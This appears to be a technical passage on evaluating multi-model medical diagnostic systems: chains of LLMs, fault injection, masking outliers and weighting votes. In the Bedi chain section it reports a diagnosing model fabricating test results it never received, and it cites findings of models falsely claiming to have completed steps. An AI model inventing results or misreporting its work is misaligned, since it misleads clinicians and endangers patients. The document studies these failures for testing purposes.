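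Instructions can make members more resistant to their peers. On 120 difficult MedQA questions, telling the model to review its peers critically cut how often it adopted their wrong answer from 64 to 12 per cent, and warning it that peers may be wrong cut this to 37 per cent. But all the peers in this test were wrong, so any instruction to distrust them would have appeared to help. When Hao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer independently on the general questions where it seemed most likely to follow its peers, harmful changes fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. A developer who wants to use such an instruction should therefore repeat the test with peers who are right.

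## Testing the handoffs in a diagnostic chain

The answer-change test suits a panel, whose members receive competing answers to the same question. A member of a chain works only from what it receives, and the error may be an omission. If nobody ordered a needed blood test, a later member has no wrong statement to correct. To find such failures, a developer has to run the whole chain on recorded patient cases and check the final diagnosis.

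Models do much worse when they have to collect the facts themselves. *Full-Body AI Agent* reports that three early models lost 11 to 13 points of accuracy when they had to do this on the 2,400 abdominal-pain cases assembled by Hager and colleagues. Newer models still have this problem. In *MedConsultBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.76 to 0.52 when it had to follow a clinical workflow. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), ten open-weight models had to request the evidence in real emergency chest-pain cases, and the best model was right in only about half of them.

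### A chain built from the best models

Bedi and colleagues used the same 2,400 cases to test whether the best model for each task makes the best chain. They set aside 20 cases for writing prompts and split the rest into a development half and a test half of 1,190 each, with the same mix of diseases. On the development half, eight models each did all three tasks alone, and the top model for each task won a place:

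- **Gathering:** GPT-4o. The measure was coverage divided by the average number of tests ordered. Coverage is the share of the guideline-recommended kinds of examination, blood test and scan that the model requested. A model needed coverage above 0.5 to qualify.
- **Interpreting:** GPT-4.1, the most accurate at labelling laboratory values.
- **Diagnosing:** Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranked the right disease first for 78.0 per cent of patients.

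On the test half, this "Best of Breed" chain diagnosed 67.7 per cent of patients correctly, a lower share than 23 of the 25 other chains and seven of the eight single models. The top chain reached 77.4 per cent with nearly the opposite assignment, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered and interpreted and GPT-4o diagnosed. However, the "Best of Breed" chain labelled more laboratory values correctly than the top chain (85.5 against 82.8 per cent).

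The top chain was right on 174 patients whom the Best of Breed chain got wrong. The two accuracies imply that the reverse happened for only 58, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the ten-point gap somewhat overstates the top chain's advantage, because that chain was the highest scorer of 26 on those same patients and probably had some luck. The median of the other 25 chains was 73.2 per cent, 5.5 points above the Best of Breed chain.

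### Where the chain lost its patients

The problems began with the first model in the chain, which gathered the information. Bedi and colleagues judged that GPT-4o stopped gathering without essential information in 84 cases (7.1 per cent), against 23 (1.9 per cent) for the top chain. The averages suggest that blood tests were the bigger gap, although Bedi and colleagues particularly mention missing scans in pancreatitis. GPT-4o requested as many scans per patient as the top chain's gatherer (1.3), but only 1.7 laboratory tests against 4.3. Pancreatitis, for which guidelines recommend measuring the enzymes lipase or amylase in the blood, also had the largest drop in accuracy, from 67.6 per cent in the top chain to 54.2.

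The last member, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then made things worse. It was not allowed to order tests at that point, but it tried to in 165 cases (13.9 per cent) and made up test results in the same number. The top chain made up results in 5 cases (0.4 per cent). Suppose the gatherer in the appendicitis example stops after the blood tests. The diagnosing member tries to order a CT scan, gets no result, and writes that the scan shows a normal appendix. A clinician reading the final text would have no reason to trust this finding less than the real ones. When Gemini worked alone on the development half, it could order the scan and get the actual report.

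Bedi and colleagues' counts only partly support their explanation that the last member invented results in reaction to missing information. It invented results in 165 cases, but information was insufficient in 84, so in at least 81 cases it made up a result although the gatherer had, by their classification, collected enough.

The choice of gatherer mattered a lot. This table groups the chains by their first model, the gatherer, and omits o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which each gathered in only one chain.

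| Gathering member | Chains | Coverage | Patients diagnosed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 0.45–0.46 | 67.4–71.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.59–0.60 | 69.2–71.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 0.62–0.63 | 74.7–75.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 0.71 | 75.9–77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 0.79–0.80 | 73.2–76.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 0.81–0.83 | 72.4–75.4 |

GPT-4o was chosen for the chain because it ordered few tests, which the selection measure rewards. Inside the chain it ordered even fewer, so its score on that measure rose even though its coverage fell below the 0.5 that the selection rule required. Across all the systems, the measure had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy. High coverage does not guarantee an accurate diagnosis either, since a chain of three DeepSeek-R1 models reached a coverage of 0.76 but diagnosed only 54 per cent of patients correctly.

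The choice of interpreting member had little effect on accuracy, which varied by at most 1.7 points among chains that differed only in their interpreter. When the interpreter came after Gemini 1.5 Pro, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o as the interpreter raised the share of correct labels from 78.2 to 85.3 per cent, but the share of correct diagnoses rose only from 74.7 to 74.8 per cent. One likely reason is that every member received the full conversation so far, so the diagnosing member could read the white cell count itself and ignore a wrong label.

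### Weak only in combination

In three chains, GPT-4o gathered information and GPT-4.1 interpreted it; only the last model differed. The first column of figures comes from the development half and the second from the test half.

| Last member | Doing all three tasks alone | Last in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.0 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.1 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0 | 71.8 |

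The order is exactly reversed. Gemini was the strongest of the three alone but the weakest behind these two partners, so testing the models individually would not have identified it as the weak member.

Bedi and colleagues call this the "optimization paradox", but part of it comes from how they measured the components. Gemini's 78 per cent was its score when it also chose the tests, so it doesn't measure how well Gemini diagnoses from a record that another model has collected. GPT-4o and Gemini were both tried as the last model in chains with the same four gatherers, and GPT-4o scored about one to three points higher with each. A fairer component test would give every candidate the same collected records, including some with an important test missing.

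They also suggest that models from different families communicate in incompatible ways. Chains of three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2 per cent, compared with 74.3 for three copies of one model and 74.8 for two copies of one model and one of another. These differences were not significant at their corrected threshold. All six chains of three different models also used GPT-4o for gathering, Gemini 2.0 Flash for diagnosis, or both, so the effect of mixing cannot be separated from the effect of those two choices. Replacing only the gatherer in the Best of Breed chain with Claude raised its accuracy from 67.7 to 73.2 per cent, although the chain still contained three different models.

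A developer should therefore use the development half to compare whole chains. Choosing among eight models for each of three places gives 512 possible chains, which is too many to test on most budgets. Changing one place at a time takes only 21 runs per round, and the developer can keep the best change and repeat. The developer then runs the best chain found once on the test half.

The exact figures won't carry over to other systems. The patients came from one Boston hospital and all had one of four diseases, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the diagnosing member could not send a case back to the gatherer. Newer models may also invent fewer results. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that false claims of having completed a step were concentrated in two weaker Qwen3 models, while the errors of stronger models were mostly skipped confirmations or failures to check what a tool returned.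 But developers often use cheaper models for some steps in a chain, and those models are more likely to make things up.

### Inserting an error on purpose

An end-to-end test shows that a diagnostic chain fails some patients, but tracing each failure to its source is slow. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) studied 95 failed runs on general tasks and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. In one set of runs, the median was 8.5 steps for misread observations and 5 for made-up facts, though there were only ten misread observations.

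*Fault injection* avoids the search by putting a known error into a working system and seeing how far it travels. Engineers have long used it for faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, provides a good model for clinical work. Starting from 193 verified runs on simulated patient records, Ghafouri made 416 copies with one error each, and tested whether other models noticed. The same design measures how errors spread if the chain continues from the altered copy:

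1. Run the chain on recorded patients and save the text at every handoff.
2. Choose a stage, copy its output and change one thing, such as "15.2, high" to "15.2, normal".
3. Make a second copy with a harmless change, such as listing the same results in another order.
4. Let the later members continue from the original and from each copy, with the same settings.
5. Compare the final diagnoses patient by patient.

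If the faulty copy loses $l$ correct diagnoses and gains $g$ over $n$ patients, the error costs

$$\Delta = \frac{l-g}{n}$$

Suppose that among 200 patients, the wrong label makes 30 correct diagnoses wrong and 8 wrong ones correct. Accuracy falls by 11 points, and the net loss of 22 diagnoses is well above the roughly 6 ($\sqrt{38}$) that chance would typically produce. If the harmless change makes 9 correct diagnoses wrong and 8 wrong ones correct, about half a point of the drop may be unrelated to the label. Those 17 changes also show how unstable the chain is when no error has been introduced.

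That instability can be large. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which inserted faults into the tools of six models, reports that two runs without any fault agreed only 63.3 per cent of the time. Against that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The instability is also why the comparison should include all patients, not just those the chain first diagnosed correctly, since the chain will get some of those wrong on any repeat. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a tool fault inserted, nine model configurations each failed 32 to 68 per cent of the clinical record tasks they had solved without one. Some of those failures may also have occurred on a repeat without the fault.

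#### Which errors to insert

Each stage of a chain has its own likely errors. Most of the errors below are adapted from fault types described by Ghafouri and by Zhan and colleagues.

| Stage | Error to insert | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Delete the request for lipase or the scan, then declare the search finished | Whether anyone notices a gap |
| Retrieval | Return an old result, or another patient's | Whether anyone checks date and identity |
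| Interpreting | Label a high value normal, or change its unit | Whether anyone returns to the number |
| Diagnosing | Report a test that nobody carried out | Whether anyone compares the report with the record |

The last of these needs a reviewer after the diagnosing member, because otherwise the error goes straight to the clinician.

An error planted to test a handoff should look like ordinary output, because a developer who tests only with error messages will think the chain is much safer than it is. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, models treated a fault as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials with no fault, so even the lower figure overstates how well they detect errors.

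An inserted error also has to matter clinically. *ClinVerse* (2026) replaced a random 10 to 20 per cent of examination values with a model's predictions, and diagnostic accuracy stayed stable. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), replacing only the decisive results with normal findings cut overall accuracy from 86.5 to 22.2 per cent. Random errors mostly affect values that the diagnosis does not depend on or differ little from the true values, so a test built from them will probably miss the dangerous errors. Clinicians can screen the errors before the test. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, judged that 87 per cent of a sample of inserted errors could change a patient's diagnosis or management.

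Omissions and the order in which errors and corrections appear are worth testing separately. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) removes key points as well as altering numbers, and compares a wrong passage followed by a correct one with the reverse order. In a chain, comparing the two orders can show whether a late correction undoes an early mistake.

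The developer must then confirm that the error reached the intended member. Zhan and colleagues tested a safeguard by inserting temporary tool failures, but the safeguard's preliminary check could use up the failure before it reached the model. The safeguard had looked helpful in that test, but when they aimed the failure at the model's own request, it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's success by 2.75 points. The developer should also count patients for whom the chain never reaches the inserted error, because leaving them out would make the error look more harmful than it is.

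#### From harm to risk

Fault injection measures how much harm an error does once it is present. To get the expected loss of accuracy, the developer also has to know how often each error occurs:

$$\text{expected loss} \approx \sum_k f_k\,\Delta_k$$

where $f_k$ is the share of patients with error $k$. If a wrong label affects 30 per cent of patients and costs 2 points where it occurs, it lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points. A missing scan that affects 7 per cent but costs 30 points lowers it by 2.1, so the developer should work on the gatherer first. (These numbers are invented, and the sum assumes that errors rarely coincide.) The frequencies have to come from ordinary runs that someone has checked by hand.

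Tests should record the intermediate steps as well as the final diagnosis. Ghafouri deleted a required laboratory check from 38 runs, and the benchmark's grader passed all of them because the resulting order was still correct. A chain that skips such a check is right only by luck and will fail on the next patient whose result is unusual. One remedy is to report, at each stage, how many patients have been handled correctly at every stage so far. *MedChain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for 2,362 cases across five stages from referral to treatment.

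### Suggestions at a moment of doubt

The same error may do more harm at some points in a consultation than at others. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) looked for those points in simulated consultations based on 214 MedQA cases. GPT-4.1 played every role. A doctor questioned a patient for ten turns, could then consult a specialist for five, and named its best diagnosis at every turn. A *fault point* was a turn at which this diagnosis changed sharply, meaning that its similarity to the previous diagnosis was in the lowest tenth of all turns. Many fault points fell early in the interview or at the start of the specialist consultation.

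They then repeated cases with a suggestion inserted at the fault point, to simulate advice from a human colleague. Another copy of GPT-4.1, which had the correct answer, wrote each suggestion, which pointed to the right or wrong field of medicine, with or without reasons. The figures are the percentages of final diagnoses that were correct.

| Cases | No hint | Right hint | Right, with reasons | Wrong hint | Wrong, with reasons |
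|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases | 50 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| 25 cases, hint during patient interview | 60 | 60 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Same 25, hint during specialist consultation | 60 | 60 | 52 | 40 | 48 |
| Same 25, hints in both | 60 | 76 | 60 | 40 | 36 |
| 21 cases with diagnoses far from the truth | 19 | 33 | 48 | 33 | 29 |

The clearest sign of harm is that a wrong hint during the interview lowered diagnostic accuracy from 60 to 32 per cent, or seven fewer correct diagnoses among 25 patients. In the larger set of 50 patients, a wrong hint led to one fewer correct diagnosis.

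The baselines make the other results hard to interpret. Without any hint, accuracy was 58 per cent on all 214 cases but 50, 60 and 19 per cent on the smaller sets. In the last row, even wrong hints seem to help, probably because those 21 cases were selected for having gone badly the first time, so almost any second attempt would look better. The headline gain of up to 40 per cent seems to depend on the same 19 per cent baseline, which the paper also gives for a different set of 25 cases. Four patients out of 21 is 19 per cent, but no whole number of patients out of 25 gives that figure.

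It is also unclear whether wrong hints do more harm at fault points than at other moments. In a separate test, the researchers gave hints at a fixed moment, after the interview, and wrong hints did not reduce accuracy. But the baseline in that test was only 25.4 per cent, so its result is not comparable with the fault-point result. A direct test would insert the same wrong hint into the same cases at a fault point and at a random turn. Until someone runs it, developers should test errors at several moments, not only where the diagnosis wavers.

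### Bias written into a member's instructions

Mistakes can also come from the instructions a model receives before it sees the patient. Hassan, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, using a similar simulated clinic and again GPT-4.1. They added a sentence to the doctor's instructions that expressed one of 22 cognitive biases, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, or one of 11 prejudices about patients, such as prejudice about their race or weight. They ran each of these 33 conditions and an unbiased baseline on 25 cases from MedQA and 25 text versions of cases from a medical journal's image quiz, for a total of roughly 1,700 encounters.

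Accuracy without bias was 80 per cent on MedQA and 52 per cent on the journal cases. The largest drop from a cognitive bias was 32 points, when premature closure reduced MedQA accuracy to 48 per cent. The largest drops from a prejudice were 24 points, for race on MedQA and for weight on the journal cases. The doctor could consult a specialist who had not been instructed to be biased, but this evidently did not prevent the losses.

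These maxima come from 66 comparisons with 25 cases each, so chance probably inflated them. Premature closure lowered the score by only 8 points on the journal cases, and weight lowered it by only 4 on MedQA. The median drop was 12 points, or three of 25 cases.

All 66 comparisons came out below the baseline, but this is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because the 33 comparisons on each set of cases share one baseline of 25 patients. If that baseline score was high by chance, every bias would look harmful. In the fault-point study, GPT-4.1 scored 58 per cent on the full MedQA set in a similar simulation, which is lower than the biased doctors' average of 67 per cent. With some other models, bias left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

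The added sentences are also blunter than most real bias. The one for premature closure told the doctor it had already decided the patient had cancer and had stopped considering anything else. A model that then diagnoses cancer is partly following instructions. Where the bias enters also seems to matter. When Liu, Mehta and colleagues put the same biases into a colleague's suggestion, premature closure caused a drop of 2 points instead of 32, and overconfidence a drop of 6 instead of 24. Samples of 25 and 50 cases are too small to establish how large this difference is. It still makes sense to test a member's standing instructions separately from the messages it receives, because a flaw in the instructions affects every patient.

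### Keeping unrelated tasks apart

Dividing work among models can also keep errors from spreading. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on batches of 5 to 80 unrelated tasks, such as finding a research abstract, extracting a field from a discharge note or calculating a dose. It compared a single model that received the whole batch with an *orchestrator*, a program that sent each task to a separate worker with one tool and then collected the answers.

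| | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate workers, all four models | 90.6 | 65.3 |
| One model for the batch, all four models | 73.1 | 16.6 |
| Separate workers, GPT-4.1-mini | 96 | 91.4 |
| One model for the batch, GPT-4.1-mini | 96 | 33.9 |

The rows for GPT-4.1-mini are the better evidence, because two of the other models, Llama 2 70B and Qwen3 8B, often failed to return any readable answer for large batches when working alone. Those failures may account for part of the drop to 16.6 per cent. With 80 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini processed 3.9 million tokens (pieces of text) when working alone, compared with 60,000 with separate workers.

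Klang and colleagues think separation protects a worker because it reads only the text its own task needs. This should also stop errors from spreading, although the researchers did not trace individual errors. A worker that misreads one discharge note produces one wrong answer, and no other worker sees it. A single model keeps its earlier outputs in its context during later tasks, so one patient's value can end up in another's dose calculation.

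The workers' accuracy fell by 25 points on average as the batch grew, although batch size should not affect workers that are completely isolated. The loss most likely occurs in the orchestrator, which handles the whole list and assembles the answers, so it is the first part to test as the load grows.

Diagnosis cannot be divided up this completely, because the diagnosing member needs what the others found. These tasks also weren't clinical decisions, since each had one exact answer that a program could check. But some steps in a diagnostic chain are just as independent. For example, each blood result could go to a separate worker, which would label it using the number and its reference range, so that a mistake about the white cells would not affect the reading of the C-reactive protein. The diagnosing member should still receive the original numbers with the labels, because it could not correct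 a worker's mistake without them.

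## Masking or down-weighting members during a run

All the tests described so far use recorded cases with known answers and take place before anyone relies on the system. They can show that a member is weak overall or at one disease, but not that a normally good member has just misread a new patient's white cell count. Some systems therefore judge the members' outputs during the run, without an answer key, and limit the influence of any that look unreliable. *Masking* hides a member's output from later members, while *down-weighting* keeps the output but counts it for less.

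Either way, the system needs some sign that an output is wrong. Peng and colleagues use disagreement, assuming that a member whose output differs greatly from the others' is probably adding noise or an error.

### Masking step by step

*Cross-consistency* is the similarity of a member's output to the outputs of the other members. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Every member answers the question independently.
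2. A program compares every pair of outputs, character by character, and gives each pair a similarity. Six members make 15 pairs.
3. Each member's score is its lowest similarity to any other member.
4. The program masks the member with the lowest score.
5. The remaining members read the combined text of the previous layer and answer again, and the program returns to step 2.

If $S_{kj}$ is the similarity between the outputs of members $k$ and $j$, the member to mask is

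$$c = \arg\min_{k}\ \min_{j \neq k} S_{kj}$$

The formula masks one member per layer, but in the reported runs the program masked two per layer, reducing the group from six members to four, then two, and finally one, which wrote the final answer. This takes 13 model calls, compared with 19 for a group that keeps all six members for three layers and then adds an aggregator, so masking also saves computing time.

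### A four-member example

Suppose members A, B and C diagnose appendicitis in the man with abdominal pain, and D diagnoses a stomach infection. Their outputs have these similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | A | B | C | D | Lowest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.67 |
| **B** | 0.90 | – | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **C** | 0.80 | 0.85 | – | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
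| **D** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | – | **0.30** | **0.42** |

D is clearly the outlier, but the published rule cannot single it out. A and D tie at 0.30 because the similarity between them counts for both, and the formula has no tie-break. This happens in any table where similarity is symmetric, since the two members of the least similar pair always share the lowest score.

Masking two members per layer avoids the tie but makes the outcome worse. The rule then removes both A and D, even though A and B agree more closely than any other pair. In general, this version removes the odd member and whichever member differs from it most, and that may be the best member.

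The mean does single out D, but a developer still has to decide whether to recalculate the means after each removal. Masking the two members with the lowest means at once removes D and A, leaving B and C. Masking D first and then recalculating leaves A and B, because A's mean rises to 0.85 and C's only to 0.83. Recalculating makes more sense, since a discredited output should not affect how the others are judged. Once only two members are left, scores based on their similarity can't be used to choose between them.

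In an illustrated case, Peng and colleagues depart from the formula and compare the other members with OpenThinker 32B, which also writes the final answer. Using a fixed reference member breaks the tie, but the outcome then depends on which member is the reference. D is masked first if the reference is A, but if the reference is D, A is masked first and C second, and the only appendicitis diagnosis left is the one that most resembles D's mistaken text. OpenThinker would never be masked, although QwQ outscored it on two of the three exams.

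The algorithm printed in the paper joins all six first-layer outputs before it masks any member, and later layers carry that text forward. The remaining members would then still read the masked answers, which defeats the purpose, so an implementation should mask first and join afterwards. The algorithm also refers to the formula for diversity (100 minus similarity) where it should use similarity, so following it literally would mask a member of the most similar pair. This is almost certainly a slip in the write-up, and running the code on a small table like the one above would catch it.

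### How much masking contributed

Peng and colleagues tested masking with and without their Pareto selection of members. These are the percentages of NEJMQA questions that each version answered correctly.

| | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Older, larger members | 54.4 | 62.6 |
| Selected members | 66.0 | 72.1 |

Masking added just over 8 points to the older group's score and 6 to the selected group's. Switching from the older group to the selected one added more, about 12 points without masking and 9 with it. Missing answers distorted the main comparison of layered groups, but they explain little of the gain from masking. Precision, which excludes missing answers, also rose with masking, by 7.6 points in the older group and 4.9 in the selected one.

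The exact sizes are less certain. The paper's main table gives 69.9 per cent for the full method, not 72.1, and with the lower figure the gain from masking the selected members falls to 3.9 points. As noted earlier, the two tables also disagree about the unmasked older group.

Two other versions tested whether agreement is the right basis for masking. Masking members at random scored 61.2 per cent. Masking them in a fixed order, starting with the lowest diversity score (how much a model's own answers vary in wording), scored 66.1 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the paper does not make clear which members took part. Its comparison lists both versions between a baseline with the older members and the full method with the selected ones.

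| If the random and fixed-order runs used | No masking | Random | Fixed order | By agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the older members | 54.4 | 61.2 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| the selected members | 66.0 | 61.2 | 66.1 | 72.1 |

In the first row, random masking achieves most of the gain, masking by agreement adds only 1.4 points, and the fixed order beats agreement. This would mean that the benefit comes mainly from giving the models less to read. In the second row, random masking does harm, and masking by agreement beats it by almost 11 points. The case for cross-consistency depends on this second pattern. A developer can test which pattern applies to a new group by running the same members three times, once with no masking, once with random masking and once with masking by agreement.

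### When the odd one out is right

One exam question in the paper shows how agreement can be a poor guide to the correct answer. It gives the admission blood results of a 75-year-old man with pancreatitis caused by gallstones and asks how severe the inflammation is by Ranson's criteria. The correct answer is that the severity cannot be calculated yet, because the full score also needs measurements from the first 48 hours. Of the ten single models whose responses Peng and colleagues print, only GPT-5.1 gave that answer, while the others chose mild, medium or severe. If those ten had formed a panel, masking by agreement might well have removed GPT-5.1. The masked group of six did get the question right, although OpenThinker, run on its own, had answered "severe".

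Questions that only the minority answered correctly seem to have been rare on this exam. Peng and colleagues count 5 among the 655 NEJMQA questions, compared with 187 that only the majority answered correctly. With a ratio of about 37 to 1, siding with the majority is clearly the better choice.

Other tests are much less one-sided. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so only a minority had the right answer on about 14 per cent. The same share of 655 questions would be 92 instead of 5. Fifteen models are more likely than six to include one that is right, perhaps by luck. But when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so a wrong answer can look like a consensus.

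Agreement is an even poorer guide when the members are copies of one model. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among repeated answers from the same model. Six such copies are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.6 independent members by the earlier formula for effective group size. Agreement can still be a useful guide on hard questions if the wrong answers differ from one another. They may differ on an open question about a rare disease, but probably won't if the disease closely resembles a common one.

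The rule could also mask a model because its writing style differs from the others'. Phi-4, the only selected member outside the Qwen2.5 family, scored highest of the six on the health part of MMLU-Pro, with 70.5 per cent. A program that compares text character by character may give the five Qwen2.5 models higher agreement scores because they write alike. This did not happen in the illustrated case, where a Qwen2.5 model had the lowest agreement, but anyone using such a group should count how often the program masks the best member.

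### The condition for masking to help

Take the cases in which the members disagree and masking removes the minority. Let $N_{\text{maj}}$ be the number of cases where only the majority is right, and $N_{\text{min}}$ the number where only the minority is right. Without masking, the next model reads both sides. It turns a right majority into a wrong answer at rate $c$ and corrects a wrong majority at rate $r$. If we assume that with masking it simply follows the majority, masking changes accuracy over $n$ cases by

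$$\Delta = \frac{c\,N_{\text{maj}} - r\,N_{\text{min}}}{n}$$

so it helps when

$$\frac{N_{\text{maj}}}{N_{\text{min}}} > \frac{r}{c}$$

Whether masking helps therefore depends on the next model as much as on the members. If that model accepts any dissent equally often ($r = c$), masking helps whenever the majority is right more often than the minority. But masking removes useful information from a model that can distinguish good dissent from bad, for which $r$ is much higher than $c$.

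Wrong dissent outnumbered right dissent by 187 to 5, so masking can do harm only if the next model accepts right dissent more than 37 times as readily as wrong dissent, which is hard to imagine. The formula can also be used to check the reported gain of 6.1 points, or 40 of the 655 questions. To produce that gain, the unmasked group must have overturned 21 to 24 per cent of the right majorities, a high rate that would mean it handled disagreement badly.

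The condition is harder to meet on difficult questions. With three equally accurate, independent members and two possible diagnoses, $N_{\text{maj}}/N_{\text{min}}$ equals $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is each member's accuracy. The table below uses invented rates of $c = 0.05$ and $r = 0.20$, so the majority must be right at least four times as often as the minority.

| 1,000 patients | Only majority right | Only minority right | Diagnoses gained by masking |
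|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.90 | 243 | 27 | +7 |
| Accuracy 0.80 | 384 | 96 | 0 |
| Accuracy 0.70 | 441 | 189 | −16 |
| Accuracy 0.90, with a shared error on 5% of patients | 231 | 76 | −4 |

In the last row, two members make the same mistake on 50 of the patients and the third is right. These shared mistakes turn the gain into a loss. The break-even point is just over 3 per cent of patients.

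If members' errors are independent, a lone dissenter is more likely to be wrong in a bigger group. When six members are each right 60 per cent of the time, a five-to-one split favours the five by odds of about 5 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 for a two-to-one split among three. If their errors are correlated, the larger majority adds much less assurance, although the split looks just as convincing.

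Developers can count $N_{\text{maj}}$ and $N_{\text{min}}$ on the recorded cases they already have, again separately for each dangerous disease.

Some methods keep the minority's output and try to identify when it should override the majority's. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses the course of the debate as well as the votes to look for such cases. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examines the members' reasoning instead of counting their answers. Both methods are meant to raise $r$ in the formula without raising $c$. This is more ambitious than masking, and more attractive where the minority is often right.

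### Weighting by past accuracy

The most straightforward alternative is to weight members by their record on earlier cases, which uses known answers instead of resemblance. The measured gains are small. In *A Weighted Voting Approach for Traditional Chinese Medicine Formula Classification*, a plain vote among specially trained models was right in 75.79 per cent of cases, compared with 76.47 per cent for a vote weighted by each model's accuracy.

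One reason may be that the weights were nearly equal. If each member's weight is its accuracy, a member that is 90% accurate counts only 1.3 times as much as one that is 70% accurate. With the log-odds formula given earlier, it would count 2.6 times as much.

Weighting members' votes should matter most when the members differ widely in accuracy. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* cites earlier research in which equal weights did well as long as the members differed little in accuracy. The voting results in *PersianMedQA* (2025) fit this. Three GPT models averaged 70.4 per cent accuracy, and their combined vote scored 2.8 points below the best of them. Five open-weight models from mixed sources averaged 67.9 per cent, and their combined vote scored 3.3 points above the best of them. *PersianMedQA* attributes the difference to the variety of model families. But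 the best GPT model was 12.7 points above its group's average, while the best open-weight model was only 2.5 points above its group's, so unequal accuracy could explain much of the difference.

A ranked list preserves more of a minority's view than a single answer does. *Human–AI collectives* gives a diagnosis one point if a member ranks it first, half a point if second and a third of a point if third, then multiplies the points by the member's weight. Suppose two members rank a stomach infection first and appendicitis second, while a third lists only appendicitis. The stomach infection wins a simple vote two to one, but the diagnoses tie at 2 points each under this scoring. Giving the third member any extra weight then puts appendicitis ahead.

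Developers can also learn the weights from data. *Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering* starts with equal weights, counts each model's errors on 80 per cent of the questions, and holds back the other 20 per cent for validation.

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) shows that the accuracy gap between a main model and a second one determines how many more questions the second can turn from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Training a single overall weight cannot remove this limit, because the weight is the same for both kinds of question.

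*HalluCXR* (2026) combined six models that read chest X-rays, weighting each model separately for each finding by its past precision and specificity on that finding. The weighting mainly removed false findings. The group still missed 51.9 per cent of real findings, about the same as the 53.0 per cent missed by a simple vote that required three of the six models to agree.

### Weighting by stated confidence

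Confidence has an advantage over past accuracy because it can change from patient to patient. A usually reliable member can report low confidence for a particular patient.

In *MediHive*, Wang and Yang (2026) built a medical panel from five copies of Llama 3.1 70B. The copies choose their own specialties, answer, debate if they disagree, and revise over several rounds. Each one states a confidence between 0 and 1. If the panel never reaches the required level of agreement (four of the five, for example), a program adds up the confidence behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

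Without this weighting, accuracy fell from 84.3 to 82.4 per cent on MedQA, and from 78.4 to 76.6 on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions based on research abstracts. The drop on MedQA amounts to about 24 of 1,273 questions. Wang and Yang did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

Chance may have played a part, because twenty-four questions is a lot for a rule that can change the outcome in so few situations. Two members can contribute at most 2.0 in total, so three members who each state a confidence of 0.67 or more will always outweigh them. The weighting can therefore overturn a majority of three only if that majority is quite unsure. Otherwise it mainly breaks ties, such as a two-two split with the fifth vote elsewhere.

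Adding raw confidences can also give too little weight to the members who are most sure. If three members are 55 per cent sure of a stomach infection and two are 80 per cent sure of appendicitis, the stomach infection wins by 1.65 to 1.60. If those figures were real probabilities and the members were independent, weighting each vote by its log-odds would favour appendicitis by 2.77 to 0.60.

However, the confidence figures usually aren't real probabilities. Wang and Yang describe theirs as a self-assessment, and *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) notes that models are generally poor at estimating their own ability unless developers tune them for it. Wang and Yang also saw "collective high-confidence error", in which all five members confidently gave the same wrong answer. This typically happened with rare conditions or unusual presentations. Masking can't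 help there either, because no output stands out.

One remedy is to give more weight to models whose stated confidence has matched their accuracy in the past. *HalluCXR* weighted models by their calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Gemini 3 Flash, with an error of 0.113, got 39.5 per cent of the total weight, and Qwen2-VL, with 0.725, got 6.2 per cent. The weighted group missed 35.8 per cent of real findings, far fewer than the vote requiring three models, but only about half of the findings it reported were real. *HalluCXR* recommends this version for screening, where a missed disease is worse than a false alarm.

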